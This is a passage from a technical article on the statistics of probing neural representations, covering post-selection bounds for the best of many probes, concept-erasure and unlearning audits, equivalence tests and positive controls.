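| Ordinary, ignoring selection | 53.9% | 53.9% | 53.9% |
| Bonferroni | 50.6% | 50.6% | 50.6% |
| Conditional | 53.8% | 51.3% | 41.7% |
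| Hybrid | 53.7% | 51.2% | 49.8% |

The hybrid bound is never far below the better of the two valid alternatives. But in the case where the top probes perform most similarly, it is slightly too low to show that the winning probe beats chance, while the Bonferroni bound is high enough.

A cruder compromise is to calculate a conditional bound with 4.5% error and a simultaneous bound with 0.5% error, then report the higher. Sood proves that the hybrid always does at least as well as this method, but finds no setting in which the hybrid gains much power. With the runner-up at 56%, the cruder method gives a bound of 49.7%, almost the same as the hybrid's.

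*Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) found that hybrid intervals performed very well in simulations comparing interval widths. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) points out that the hybrid method relies on normal data with a known or estimable covariance, and that the reserved error keeps its interval from quite matching the ordinary one even when the winner is obvious.

The hybrid also gives up part of the conditional guarantee. A conditional bound is correct in at least 95% of the searches that a particular probe wins. A hybrid or simultaneous bound is correct in at least 95% of all searches, but it may be wrong in more than 5% of those that a particular probe wins. The weaker guarantee is enough for a presence claim, which does not depend on which probe wins. Researchers who make a claim about layer 20 because layer 20 won have more reason to want the conditional guarantee.

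### Data carving and randomised selection

Another way to avoid very low bounds is to keep some information out of the selection. Sample splitting does this by selecting the probe on the first part of the data and computing the bound from the second, but it discards the usable information left in the winner's score on the first part. Data carving, which Fithian and colleagues introduced, computes the bound from all the data and conditions only on the probe having won on the first part.

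Suppose the winner scores 56.5% on each half of the 1,000 examples. The second half alone gives a lower bound of 52.9%. If the probe won the first half by a wide margin, conditioning on the win hardly restricts its first-half score, and the carved bound is close to the 53.9% from an ordinary calculation on all 1,000 examples. If it won narrowly, the first half adds little to the bound from the second.

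Fithian and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, for any test based on splitting there is another valid test that is at least as powerful whatever the true value, and sometimes more powerful. In their simplest example, with two equally precise measurements, the interval from splitting is longer than necessary by an amount that approaches 41% as the true effect grows. Splitting is still much easier to carry out, because it doesn't require calculating how selection changed the distribution.

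Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, add randomness to the choice itself. Instead of always taking the highest score, they select candidate j with probability proportional to

exp(sⱼ/(τ·D)),

where sⱼ is its score, D measures the spread of the scores and τ controls the amount of randomness. The expected loss in score, compared with taking the top candidate, is at most τ·ln(k) times D. For 640 probes, setting τ to 0.077 keeps this loss below half the spread.

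Under this rule, the selected probe could still have been chosen with a slightly lower score, though it would have been a little less likely. The distribution therefore has no sharp cut-off at the runner-up's score, and a close race lengthens the interval much less. In an example with normal data, intervals from the truncated normal method were 496% longer than the randomised ones. Researchers have to accept that they may report a probe other than the top scorer, and they must make the random draw only once.

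### Reporting many probes after any preselection

Researchers sometimes want to report a group of promising probes and show how each one's performance varies across examples. *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) gives a method for this that allows any preselection rule, including an unknown one. For each retained model, the method draws a band around the full distribution of a performance measure, such as per-example loss. It controls the false coverage rate, the expected share of reported bands that fail to contain the true distribution.

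The method uses all n examples for both selection and evaluation. If researchers retain m of K models and allow a false coverage rate of δ, each band extends above and below the observed distribution by

√(ln(2/q)/(2n)).

Here q is a corrected error level that shrinks as the retained share m/K falls. Sample splitting gives a band of the same form, with δ in place of q and the number of examples held back for evaluation in place of n.

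The correction widens the band considerably when researchers keep only a few probes. For one probe out of 640, with δ = 0.05 and 1,000 examples, the best version of the band extends 8.3 percentage points each way, compared with 6.1 points when the data are split in half. Under the condition Farzaneh and Simeone derive, reusing all the data gives a narrower band only if splitting would leave less than about 27% of the examples for evaluation.

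A Bonferroni correction to the same kind of band gives 7.1 points and also remains valid however researchers preselect probes from a fixed list. In this example, the new method gives a narrower band than Bonferroni only when researchers retain 26 or more of the 640 probes, so it suits reports on many probes better than a claim about one winner.

### Choosing a method for a search

Researchers can calculate a correct conditional bound only if they can state their selection rule, including what they would have reported had the scores been different. The truncated normal distribution for the winner follows from the rule "report the highest score". If the researchers would have rejected a winner in the first layer as implausible, or preferred a linear probe whose score came close, then a different set of outcomes would have led them to report this probe, and the cut-off at the runner-up's score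 would be wrong.

A selection rule with many steps may leave little information for the final test, even if analysts can write the rule down. *Inferactive data analysis* (Bi, Markovic and colleagues, 2017) compares an expert, who examines a dataset using the field's well-established methods, to a student, who tries a long list of techniques. Both may arrive at the same model, but each must declare and condition on everything they looked at. The student looked at more, so less information remains for the student's final test.

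A hybrid bound is a sensible choice if an automated search always reports the top score and the researchers can estimate the correlations between scores. If people will look at the results and use their judgement to choose a probe, a simultaneous bound is safer, and resampling keeps it from being needlessly strict when the probes are similar. With plenty of data, splitting the data so that one part is used to choose the probe and the other to compute the bound is simpler than either method.

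Researchers should also choose the method before they see the scores. If they calculate both a conditional and a Bonferroni bound, each with a 5% error rate, and report the higher one, the error rate can reach 10%. If they added probes in response to test scores, corrections based on the original list are no longer valid, and they need new test examples.

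## Why a claim of absence must hold against the strongest probe

A claim that a concept has been erased means that no probe in a stated class can read it from the representations. One probe that reads the concept is enough to disprove the claim, but a probe that scores 50% shows only that this particular probe failed. A weak probe would probably score about 50% whether or not the concept was gone.

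### Probes that the search misses

An absence claim usually covers many more probes than the suite contains. "No linear probe" includes every possible set of weights at every layer, but the running example fits only 160 linear probes, one for each combination of 32 layers and 5 regularisation strengths. A fit can miss the best weights for its layer if the penalty is too strong or training stops too early. All 160 probes could then score at chance even though a better linear probe exists.

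Held-out reselection can miss leakage that a probe in the suite detects, because the search may select a weaker probe. The selected probe's expected score is therefore at most the accuracy of the strongest probe. In the earlier example, where one of 640 probes has 53% accuracy and the rest are at chance, the held-out score averages only 50.4%. With 32 probes, one at 53% and the rest at chance, the search selects the informative probe about 45% of the time, and the held-out score averages 51.3%.

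A wider search can therefore lower the reported leakage without changing the true leakage. Researchers who report only the held-out score could make an eraser look better by adding useless probes to the suite.

### Why the best probe gives the tightest bound

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, give a formal reason to prefer the best-performing probe. They treat probing as an attempt to estimate the mutual information between a label T and a representation R:

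I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the representation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With two equally common labels, H(T) is 1 bit.

Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly, because it depends on the true probability of each label given the representation. A probe q supplies its own probabilities, and its cross-entropy H_q(T | R) is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct label. The two quantities are related by

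H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + E[KL(p ‖ q)],

where the KL divergence measures how far the probe's probabilities q are from the true ones, p. This term is never negative, so

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

Suppose a probe for a balanced binary label gives its preferred label a probability of 60% on every example and is right 60% of the time. Its cross-entropy is 0.971 bits, so the representation carries at least 0.029 bits about the label. If a second probe's probability and accuracy are both 70%, its cross-entropy is 0.881 bits and the bound rises to 0.119 bits. Both bounds are correct, but the second is tighter.

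The bound applies to cross-entropy on unlimited new data. Researchers estimate this cross-entropy from held-out examples. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 neural-network probes for each estimate, varying the depth, width and dropout rate (the share of units randomly switched off during training). They kept the probe with the lowest validation cross-entropy and scored it on a test set.

A low cross-entropy proves that the representation contains information about the label, but a high one may mean either that the representation contains little or that the probe fits badly. We cannot tell which from the score alone.

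In experiments by Pimentel and colleagues, even the best of 50 probes sometimes missed information that must have been there. They predicted parts of speech in 11 languages from BERT vectors, which depend on the whole sentence, and from fastText vectors, which depend only on the word. They assume that each BERT vector is unique, so it determines the word and cannot carry less information than the word's fastText vector. Yet the estimate for BERT was higher in only five of the languages. In Turkish, the remaining uncertainty about the part of speech was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText, so apart from sampling error, the BERT probe must have missed at least 0.13 bits. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such results to the difficulty of learning the right function from a finite training set.

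The same uniqueness assumption makes many claims of presence trivial. If every sentence produces different vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself.

Complete absence is very hard to achieve if it must hold against the strongest probe. An eraser that removes one direction gives two texts the same vector only if their original vectors differed in that direction alone, which almost never happens. In exact arithmetic, a probe with unlimited training data could therefore still recognise each text and look up its label. A claim that LEACE has erased a concept has to specify a class of probes, such as linear ones.

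### The case for simple probes

Researchers who want to know how a model organises information have a good reason to avoid powerful probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a flexible enough probe, given enough data, can learn any task from a representation that preserves its input. High accuracy may then reflect what the probe learned more than how the model represents language.

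They measured this with a control task. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word a random tag from a set of 45 and used that tag wherever the word appeared. Since the tags are arbitrary, a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table shows their results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

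| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units is much better at memorising random tags. Its 0.1-point advantage over the linear probe may therefore come from memorisation. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

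Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, although knowing a language involves a good deal of it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the measure's assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. A representation that makes words easy to identify also makes their random tags easier to learn. The paper's prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on the random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but another experiment in the paper suggested the opposite.

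In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction. They rearrange the equation for cross-entropy to show that a low value can reflect either a rich representation or a probe that has learned the task well. One representation may therefore score better than another only because its probe fits better. But a good fit cannot create information, because the equation's KL term can only raise the cross-entropy.

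They also report that selectivity and the information-based criterion agree closely on which probes are good, but their evidence is weak. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was only 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language. They consider this high because accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion correlated about as weakly.

### Whether information is there and whether it is easy to read

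Pimentel and colleagues ask how much information about the label the representation contains, whereas Hewitt and Liang ask whether the model has encoded the label in a form a simple probe can read.

In a language model trained on moves in the board game Othello, nonlinear probes could predict whether each square was empty, black or white, while linear probes did poorly. Linear probes later succeeded when researchers relabelled the pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A piece's colour depends on both whether it belongs to the player about to move and which colour that player has, a combination that a weighted sum cannot express. The linear probes had therefore done poorly on colour even though the model contained that information, organised by player.

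A control task can rule out uninteresting explanations when the claim is about how a model encodes a concept. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a chain of reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

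Filtering out unselective probes would be a mistake when testing an erasure claim. Suppose a flexible probe predicts gender from biography vectors after erasure by memorising which words are common in women's biographies. If it still works on new biographies, anyone who trains a similar probe can recover gender from the vectors. Low selectivity does not show that a concept is missing either, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats it as inconclusive.

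Researchers who only care about linear access can still restrict an absence claim to linear probes. They then need the strongest linear probe, and they cannot conclude that a nonlinear system would fail to find the concept. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so the model may be able to use information that linear probes miss.

Whether a linear probe can read a concept is also only a rough measure of how easy the concept is to read. In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) compared probes by Bayesian evidence, which favours the simplest probe that explains the data well. Across 28 tasks, the best probe depended on both the task and the representation. A nonlinear probe was sometimes better for BERT, while a linear one was enough for random representations. They warn that relying on a single probe configuration can be misleading.

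*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers another way to measure how easily a probe can read labels from representations. It counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations, including the bits needed to learn the probe. This method does not require tuning the probe for selectivity.

### An adversary at chance

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) showed early on that a failed probe can be misleading. Elazar and Goldberg trained a neural network to turn tweets into vectors that predicted sentiment but hid the author's race, which the dataset's creators had inferred from location and language. During training, a second network, the adversary, tried to predict race from the vectors, and the first network learned to make it fail. The two racial groups were equally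 common, so chance accuracy was 50%.

After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, which looked like complete erasure. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the vectors and trained a new classifier on them, with the same architecture as the adversary and the same training tweets. It reached 56.0% on the same test tweets. With 10,000 test tweets, the standard error is about 0.5 points, so neither noise nor choosing the best of several classifiers could plausibly explain the difference. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, accuracy rose to 59.7%.

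Elazar and Goldberg found leakage in all four combinations of task and attribute they tried, with new classifiers scoring between 56.0% and 63.1%. The adversary had to learn from vectors that kept changing to defeat it, whereas the new classifier could learn from fixed ones. Using larger adversaries, several adversaries at once or a greater weight on the adversary's loss reduced the leakage somewhat, but none of these changes eliminated it.

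### The same class of probe, fitted in two ways

How researchers fit a probe can matter even when every probe is linear. Sharma and Khattar (2026), in *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure*, tested this on image representations from ResNet-18, a vision network. For each of six pairs of image types, such as cats and dogs, they used LEACE to erase the difference between the two. A linear probe trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, scored about 51%. Ridge regression, which computes its weights directly from a formula, scored between 83% and 96% on the same features.

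Rounding error caused the difference. Sharma and Khattar had fitted both LEACE and the ridge probe in single precision, which stores about seven significant digits. LEACE therefore left a very small but consistent difference between the two kinds of image.

A simplified example shows why only one of the probes found it. Suppose the erased features equal +δ for cats and −δ for dogs along some direction, where δ is tiny. In gradient descent, the updates to the weight on this direction are proportional to δ, so it grows very slowly. Ridge regression on this direction alone sets the weight to

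w = δ/(δ² + λ),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is much smaller than δ², the weight is about 1/δ and the probe's output is close to +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, however small δ is.

When Sharma and Khattar fitted both the eraser and the probe in double precision, which stores about 16 digits, ridge regression also scored about 51%. Three coarser number formats gave the same result, apparently because their larger rounding errors broke up the consistent difference. Sharma and Khattar changed both steps' precision together, so the experiment does not show how much each step contributed.

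The theorem behind LEACE assumes exact arithmetic, so the high scores do not contradict it. But an audit that used only probes trained by gradient descent would have missed the fault in the single-precision version. Sharma and Khattar recommend fitting erasers in double precision and testing them with a probe that has a closed-form solution.

Double precision did not remove all the leakage. Linear accuracy was still 58.5% to 59.8% on images not used to fit the eraser. A linear probe trained on the eraser's fitting data does not detect the concept, so an audit needs separate examples for fitting the probe as well as for scoring it.

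### No probe family is always strongest

Much of the earlier work on erasure measured nonlinear leakage with a neural network that had a single hidden layer of 100 units. Simai and colleagues instead used a network with five hidden layers of 128 units each, the strongest probe in their search. They argue that a weaker probe would underestimate the remaining leakage and make the erasure look better than it was.

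They then tested their eraser with three other kinds of probe. The support vector machine (SVM) used a kernel that allows curved boundaries between classes. The nearest-neighbour probe predicted each label from the most similar training examples. The table gives each probe's accuracy at predicting gender in the biographies and dialect in two sets of tweets, one labelled by whether the tweet mentions another user and the other by sentiment.

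| | Gender, biographies | Dialect, mention tweets | Dialect, sentiment tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Four-layer network | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| SVM | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

The nearest-neighbour probe found the most leakage in the biographies and the mention tweets but the least in the sentiment tweets. Simai and colleagues conclude that their main findings do not depend on the probe family. That is reasonable for the biographies and the sentiment tweets, where every score is within about three points of the baseline. But on the mention tweets, the network probe exceeds the baseline by 2.8 points and the nearest-neighbour probe exceeds it by 7.2. A wider search does not explain the higher figure, since they tried only two settings for nearest neighbours, compared with seven for the SVM.

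Accuracy can also miss leakage when one label is more common. Suppose some erased vectors indicate a 55% chance that a tweet is in Standard American English and others indicate a 75% chance. The vectors carry information about dialect, which cross-entropy would reveal, but the most accurate prediction is "Standard American English" every time, which only matches the majority baseline.

Simai and colleagues also tested directly whether the erased vectors were statistically independent of dialect. They ran a permutation test based on a kernel measure of dependence, at the 5% level, on 20 separate samples of 1,000 sentiment tweets and 20 of 5,000. None of the tests on the smaller samples detected dependence, but ten of those on the larger samples did, when about one would be expected by chance. Some information about dialect therefore remained in the sentiment tweets, even though no probe in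 the table had beaten the baseline there by more than a point. On the original BERT vectors, all 20 tests detected dependence with only 1,000 tweets each, so the eraser had removed a great deal.

A more flexible probe can perform worse than a simpler one. In *Refit the Probe*, a network with one hidden layer scored higher than a linear probe on one model (0.852 against 0.804) but lower on another (0.517 against 0.572). Networks of this kind can closely approximate any linear probe, so the best such network should do at least as well. Training does not always find it, which is why an audit should include simple probes as well as flexible ones.

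### When a lower bound is not conservative

Researchers sometimes call a linear probe conservative because a stronger probe might recover more information. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) do so in *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, which examines machine unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. They trained linear probes to tell whether an image belonged to a class the model was supposed to have forgotten. Their "forgetting gap" is the probe's accuracy on the unlearned model minus its accuracy on a model retrained without that class. The retrained model is the baseline because even a network that has never seen a class may represent its images differently from others.

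They describe the linear probe as a "conservative lower bound" on recoverable information. That is fair when they use a high score to show that a model still separates the forgotten class. But they also propose certifying a model as having forgotten when several measures, including the probe's accuracy, are close enough to those of the retrained model. A lower bound is unsafe for that purpose, because a model can pass when a weak probe misses information it still holds.

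Another problem with the forgetting gap is that it is the difference between two lower bounds, which need not be a lower bound on the true difference. The next table compares the gaps for the Boundary Unlearning method, using the accuracies that Yu and colleagues report for linear probes and for small neural networks. The last column uses the higher-scoring probe for each model.

| Image dataset | Linear probe | Neural network | Better probe for each model |
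|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.8 points | 0.4 points | 1.4 points |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 16.6 points | 11.8 points | 13.8 points |
| ModelNet | 7.6 points | 10.9 points | 7.6 points |

On CIFAR-10, a set of everyday images, the unlearned model would fail a two-point tolerance under the linear probe and pass it under the neural network. The network recovered more information than the linear probe from the retrained model but slightly less from the unlearned one. The choice of probe matters much less for the COVID-19 result, where the gap stays above 11 points with either one.

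Neither the neural network probe nor the linear probe was consistently stronger. Across four models and seven datasets, the neural network scored higher in 8 comparisons, lower in 18 and the same in 2. The linear probe's score is a lower bound on what any probe could recover, but these results do not show how far below the true value it lies.

Yu and colleagues interpret a chance score more cautiously when the goal is to forget individual images instead of a whole class. Their linear probes could not identify the forgotten images, scoring about 50% for every unlearning method and for the retrained model. They conclude that linear probes are unsuitable for this task, not that every method succeeded. They suggest membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to test whether a particular example was in its training data.

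## From "nothing detected" to an upper bound on leakage

Suppose researchers apply an eraser, run all 640 probes and find no score significantly above chance. Complete erasure would usually give this result, but so would a small amount of leakage. To claim absence, they need to show how large the leakage could still be.

### Why a non-significant result is not evidence of absence

A significance test assumes there is no leakage and rejects that assumption only if the data fit it badly. When the test fails to reject, either there is no leakage or the test set is too small to reveal it. A probe with a true accuracy of 55% scores significantly above chance at the 5% level 94% of the time on 1,000 test examples, but only about a quarter of the time on 100. If a non-significant score counted as proof of erasure, researchers could prove erasure by collecting less data.

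Correcting for multiple comparisons makes the problem worse. The Bonferroni correction raises the passing score for 640 probes from 52.6% to 56.0%, which makes a lucky score less likely to produce a false claim that the concept is present. But if researchers declare erasure whenever no probe passes, the higher threshold also makes them more likely to miss real leakage. The probe with 55% accuracy passes only 27% of the time. With 6,400 probes, the threshold rises to 56.8% and the same probe passes 12% of the time, so adding useless probes would make erasure easier to declare.

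Dropping the correction does not help either. About 32 of 640 independent, uninformative probes would pass the 52.6% threshold by chance, so even a perfect eraser would almost always fail the test.

Researchers can make the same mistake with small differences between probes. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, suggest that when two probing set-ups differ only slightly, such as by 0.5 points, researchers might fall back on the hypothesis that they do not differ. In one of their comparisons, 16,384 test examples were too few to distinguish a linear probe from a small neural network, although their accuracies differed by 1.3 points on average. That result is compatible with either no difference or a small one.

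### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that leakage is at least ε, and researchers conclude that the concept is absent only if the data reject this hypothesis. They must fix the equivalence margin ε before seeing the data, and any leakage below it counts as absence. Drug regulators use the same approach for generic medicines, requiring a 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic and brand-name products' averages to lie between 80% and 125%.

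The usual procedure is called TOST, for "two one-sided tests". One test tries to reject a difference of ε or more, the other a difference of −ε or less, and researchers conclude equivalence only if both succeed. For erasure, the upper side usually matters most. A single probe passes at the 5% level if

â + 1.645σ ≤ 0.5 + ε,

where â is its observed accuracy and σ its standard error. The left-hand side is the ordinary 95% upper confidence bound. If a probe scores 51% on 1,000 examples, this bound is 53.6%, so it passes with a margin of five points but not with three. Accuracy well below 50% would also be leakage, since anyone could reverse the probe's predictions, so a cautious study tests both sides.

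Habbati, Merlo and colleagues used TOST in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) to study a machine unlearning method that makes an image classifier forget a class by updating only selected weights. To test whether the selection mattered, they compared the method with updating random weights and with updating all of them. They measured what remained of the forgotten class by averaging the representations of five of its images and checking how often other images from that class were closest to this average. They fixed a margin of five percentage points in advance.

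On the CIFAR-10 images, this recovery rate was 93.2% with selected weights, 93.9% with random weights and 93.6% with all weights. Every pair of methods was equivalent within the margin (p < 0.001), but this does not show that the class was absent. A model retrained without the class had a recovery rate of only 41.5%, so all three methods left much of the information about the class in the model.

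On CIFAR-100, which has finer classes, the same three comparisons showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence. The recovery rates differed by only 0.7 to 1.9 points, but they varied so much between classes that Habbati and colleagues estimated they would need about 40 classes, instead of ten, to establish equivalence. Results from a linear probe varied less, and ten classes were enough.

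The recovery rates on CIFAR-100 were also close to a retrained model's 25.5%, with no significant difference. But this measure could barely distinguish a retrained network from an untrained one, which had a rate of 22.4%, so Habbati and colleagues did not conclude that unlearning had worked as well as retraining.

### Choosing a margin, or reporting the smallest one

The margin should reflect the amount of leakage that would matter to someone using the representations. Habbati and colleagues said they chose five points because it was close to the variation between random seeds and smaller than any difference that would help an attacker. Only the second reason supports a claim about leakage, because a margin based on noise grows as the experiment gets less precise.

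He and colleagues compared two erasers using a noise-based margin, which they set by shuffling the labels. The margin was 0.023 AUROC for a large set of celebrity photographs and 0.079 for a much smaller set of chest X-rays. They describe it as a detection margin, not an acceptable amount of extra leakage.

Researchers can also report the smallest margin within which their data support equivalence, which is the upper confidence bound minus chance. Readers can then compare it with their own tolerance. But calling a result "equivalent" is uninformative unless the margin was fixed in advance, because any result is equivalent within some margin.

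In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered language models' internal activations and asked the models whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs from two models, the answers had an AUROC of 0.5007, and the smallest supported margin was below 0.15 percentage points.

This bound limits an average over the two models, so one of them could exceed it. It also covers only the yes-or-no answers. One model gave the same answer in every scored run, but its stated confidence separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647. Erasure claims have the same limitation, because a bound for one way of reading a representation does not apply to another.

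Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, report null results in a similar way. They tested whether two versions of a language model would grade research proposals more alike if both received the same facts. Providing the facts narrowed the gap by 0.060 standard deviations, with a standard error of about 0.05, which excludes an effect of 0.143 or more. They also report the smallest effect that each test had an 80% chance of detecting, so readers can judge how informative a null result is.

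### The largest upper bound covers the strongest probe

To bound the true accuracy of the strongest probe in a suite, we can calculate an ordinary 95% upper bound Uⱼ for each probe and take the largest. The result is a valid 95% upper bound, with no correction needed for the number of probes.

To see why, let b be the probe with the highest true accuracy, a_b. The largest bound is at least as high as b's own bound, so

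P(maxⱼ Uⱼ ≥ a_b) ≥ P(U_b ≥ a_b) ≥ 0.95.

The probes may be correlated in any way. Researchers do not know which probe is b, but its identity does not depend on the test scores. The winner's lower bound needed a correction because the winner is chosen using those scores.

When all the probes share a test set and score near chance, the highest score also has the highest upper bound. Researchers can therefore compute this bound by adding 1.645 standard errors to the highest score. Selecting the best probe tends to raise that score, which makes the bound more conservative.

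Berger proved the general principle in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (1980 report, 1982 journal article). Berger considered products that must meet several standards at once, such as upholstery fabric that has to be strong, colourfast and fire-resistant. The buyer tests each property at the 5% level and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. A fabric that is too weak passes the strength test at most 5% of the time, and the other tests can only make acceptance less likely.

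This is called an intersection-union test. The null hypothesis is a union, "probe 1 leaks, or probe 2 leaks, and so on", and researchers reject it only if every individual test rejects. Berger and Senn (2014), in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn*, contrast it with the union-intersection test, in which each test needs a level stricter than 5% to keep the overall level at 5%. A claim that a concept is present uses a union-intersection test, because one successful probe is enough to establish it. TOST is an intersection-union test with two parts, so neither part needs a correction.

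Berger also showed that the error rate reaches the full 5% when one property only just fails its standard and all the others are far better than required. For probes, this means that one probe leaks exactly ε while the rest leak much less. If many probes have similar accuracies, the error rate is much lower and the bound is conservative. Even so, under stricter conditions, which some sets of independent measurements meet, Berger's test is the most powerful of all tests that never change an acceptance to a rejection when the measurements improve.

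### What the bound costs in the running example

Suppose erasure is perfect and the 640 probes are independent. The best of them scores 54.9% on average with 1,000 test examples, and adding 1.645 standard errors gives an upper bound of about 57.5%. A perfect eraser would therefore almost never pass with a margin of five points. For the expected bound to equal 55%, the number of test examples n must satisfy

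(3.11 + 1.645) × 0.5/√n = 0.05,

where 3.11 is the expected maximum of 640 independent standard normal errors. The solution is about 2,260 examples. For a single probe the expected error is zero, and the same calculation gives about 270.

At these sizes, the expected bound only equals the margin, so a perfect eraser has about a 55% chance of passing with 640 probes and 50% with one. The last column of the table gives the sizes needed for an 80% chance.

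| Independent probes | Expected upper bound with 1,000 examples | Examples that put the expected bound at 55% | Examples for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.6% | 270 | 620 |
| 32 | 55.9% | 1,380 | 1,690 |
| 640 | 57.5% | 2,260 | 2,540 |
| 6,400 | 58.5% | 2,900 | 3,160 |

The upper bound is tighter when probes are correlated. With a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the expected bound for 640 probes is 54.8% on 1,000 examples and 55% on about 920.

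Smaller margins require many more examples, because the number needed grows with 1/ε². With 640 independent probes, a margin of two points requires about 14,100 examples. Imperfect erasure also increases the number needed. If every probe has a true accuracy of 52%, only three points of a five-point margin remain, and the study needs about 6,300 examples.

Researchers could get a tighter bound by choosing one probe on separate data and bounding only that one. But the bound would not cover the other 639 probes, one of which may be stronger.

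### Positive controls

Even a valid bound for 640 trained probes does not show that the training went well. If every probe had too little training data, all of them could be near chance while a better-trained probe of the same kind could read the concept. Researchers can check for this with a positive control, in which they plant a weak signal of known strength and see whether the suite finds it:

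1. Pick a random direction in the erased representations. Shift each vector by a small amount δ along it, forwards for one label and backwards for the other.
2. Choose δ so that the planted signal is as strong as the margin. If values along the direction are normally distributed with standard deviation s and unrelated to the other coordinates, a linear probe that knows the direction has an accuracy of Φ(δ/s), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For 55% accuracy, δ is 0.126s.
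3. Retrain the whole suite on the shifted vectors and score it.
4. Repeat with many random directions, average each probe's scores, and see how close the best average comes to 55%.

The averaging matters because the best of 640 useless probes also scores about 55% on any single set of 1,000 examples. Researchers should also plant signals that only a nonlinear probe can find, such as a difference in spread between the two groups.

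In a large representation, a linear probe can easily fail this check. Suppose the representation has d independent coordinates with unit variance, and the two group means lie a distance r on either side of their midpoint. A simple linear probe takes the difference between the group means in N training examples as its weights. Sampling noise adds a random vector with a squared length of about d/N to the true direction, so the probe's true accuracy is roughly

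Φ(r²/√(r² + d/N)).

With 4,096 coordinates, as in Llama-3.1-8B, and a signal that allows 55% accuracy, this gives 51.0% after training on 10,000 examples, 52.6% after 100,000 and 54.5% after a million. The probe trained on 10,000 examples would pass an equivalence test with a two-point margin if the test set were large, even though another linear probe could reach 55%.

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* describes a real case of too little training data. It uses linear probes on a model with 896 coordinates to predict where the model makes larger errors than its confidence suggests. With fewer than 450 training tokens per coordinate, or about 400,000 in total, the scores stayed close to the level the paper treats as no signal. The signal appeared above 600 tokens per coordinate. The low scores barely varied between random seeds, so their error bars were narrow and did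 not reveal the shortage of data.

The same paper found that a small neural network and a linear probe were equivalent across ten models, within a margin of 0.03 in partial correlation. But after the network's settings were tuned on separate data, the network beat the linear probe by more than 0.03 in eight of eleven comparisons. The equivalence result therefore doesn't extend to the best networks of that kind.

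Zhu and colleagues used planted changes to estimate how much data a comparison needs. They added random noise to sentence representations, trained probes to predict tense from the original and noisy versions, and measured how often a test detected a difference between the two. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, they needed 1,024 test examples when the noise variance was 0.1 and up to 16,384 when it was 0.03. Their training sets were always four times as large as their test sets, so the larger experiments had better-trained probes as well as more precise scores.

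A planted signal should be about as strong as the leakage the study is meant to rule out. Ferrara fine-tuned a model to report altered activations, and the model classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs correctly. This result shows that the measurement worked, but not that it could detect an effect close to 0.15 points.

### Testing every linear probe at once

For linear probes, researchers can test the group means instead of searching. Linear guardedness holds exactly when the means are equal, so the distance between them limits every linear probe, including those that nobody trained. With two equally common labels, the best linear predictor under squared error explains a share

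R² = ¼(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

of the variance in the label, where μ₁ and μ₀ are the group means and Σ is the covariance matrix of all the vectors. An upper confidence bound on R² therefore applies to all linear probes at once. As with a single probe, a non-significant difference between the means is not enough.

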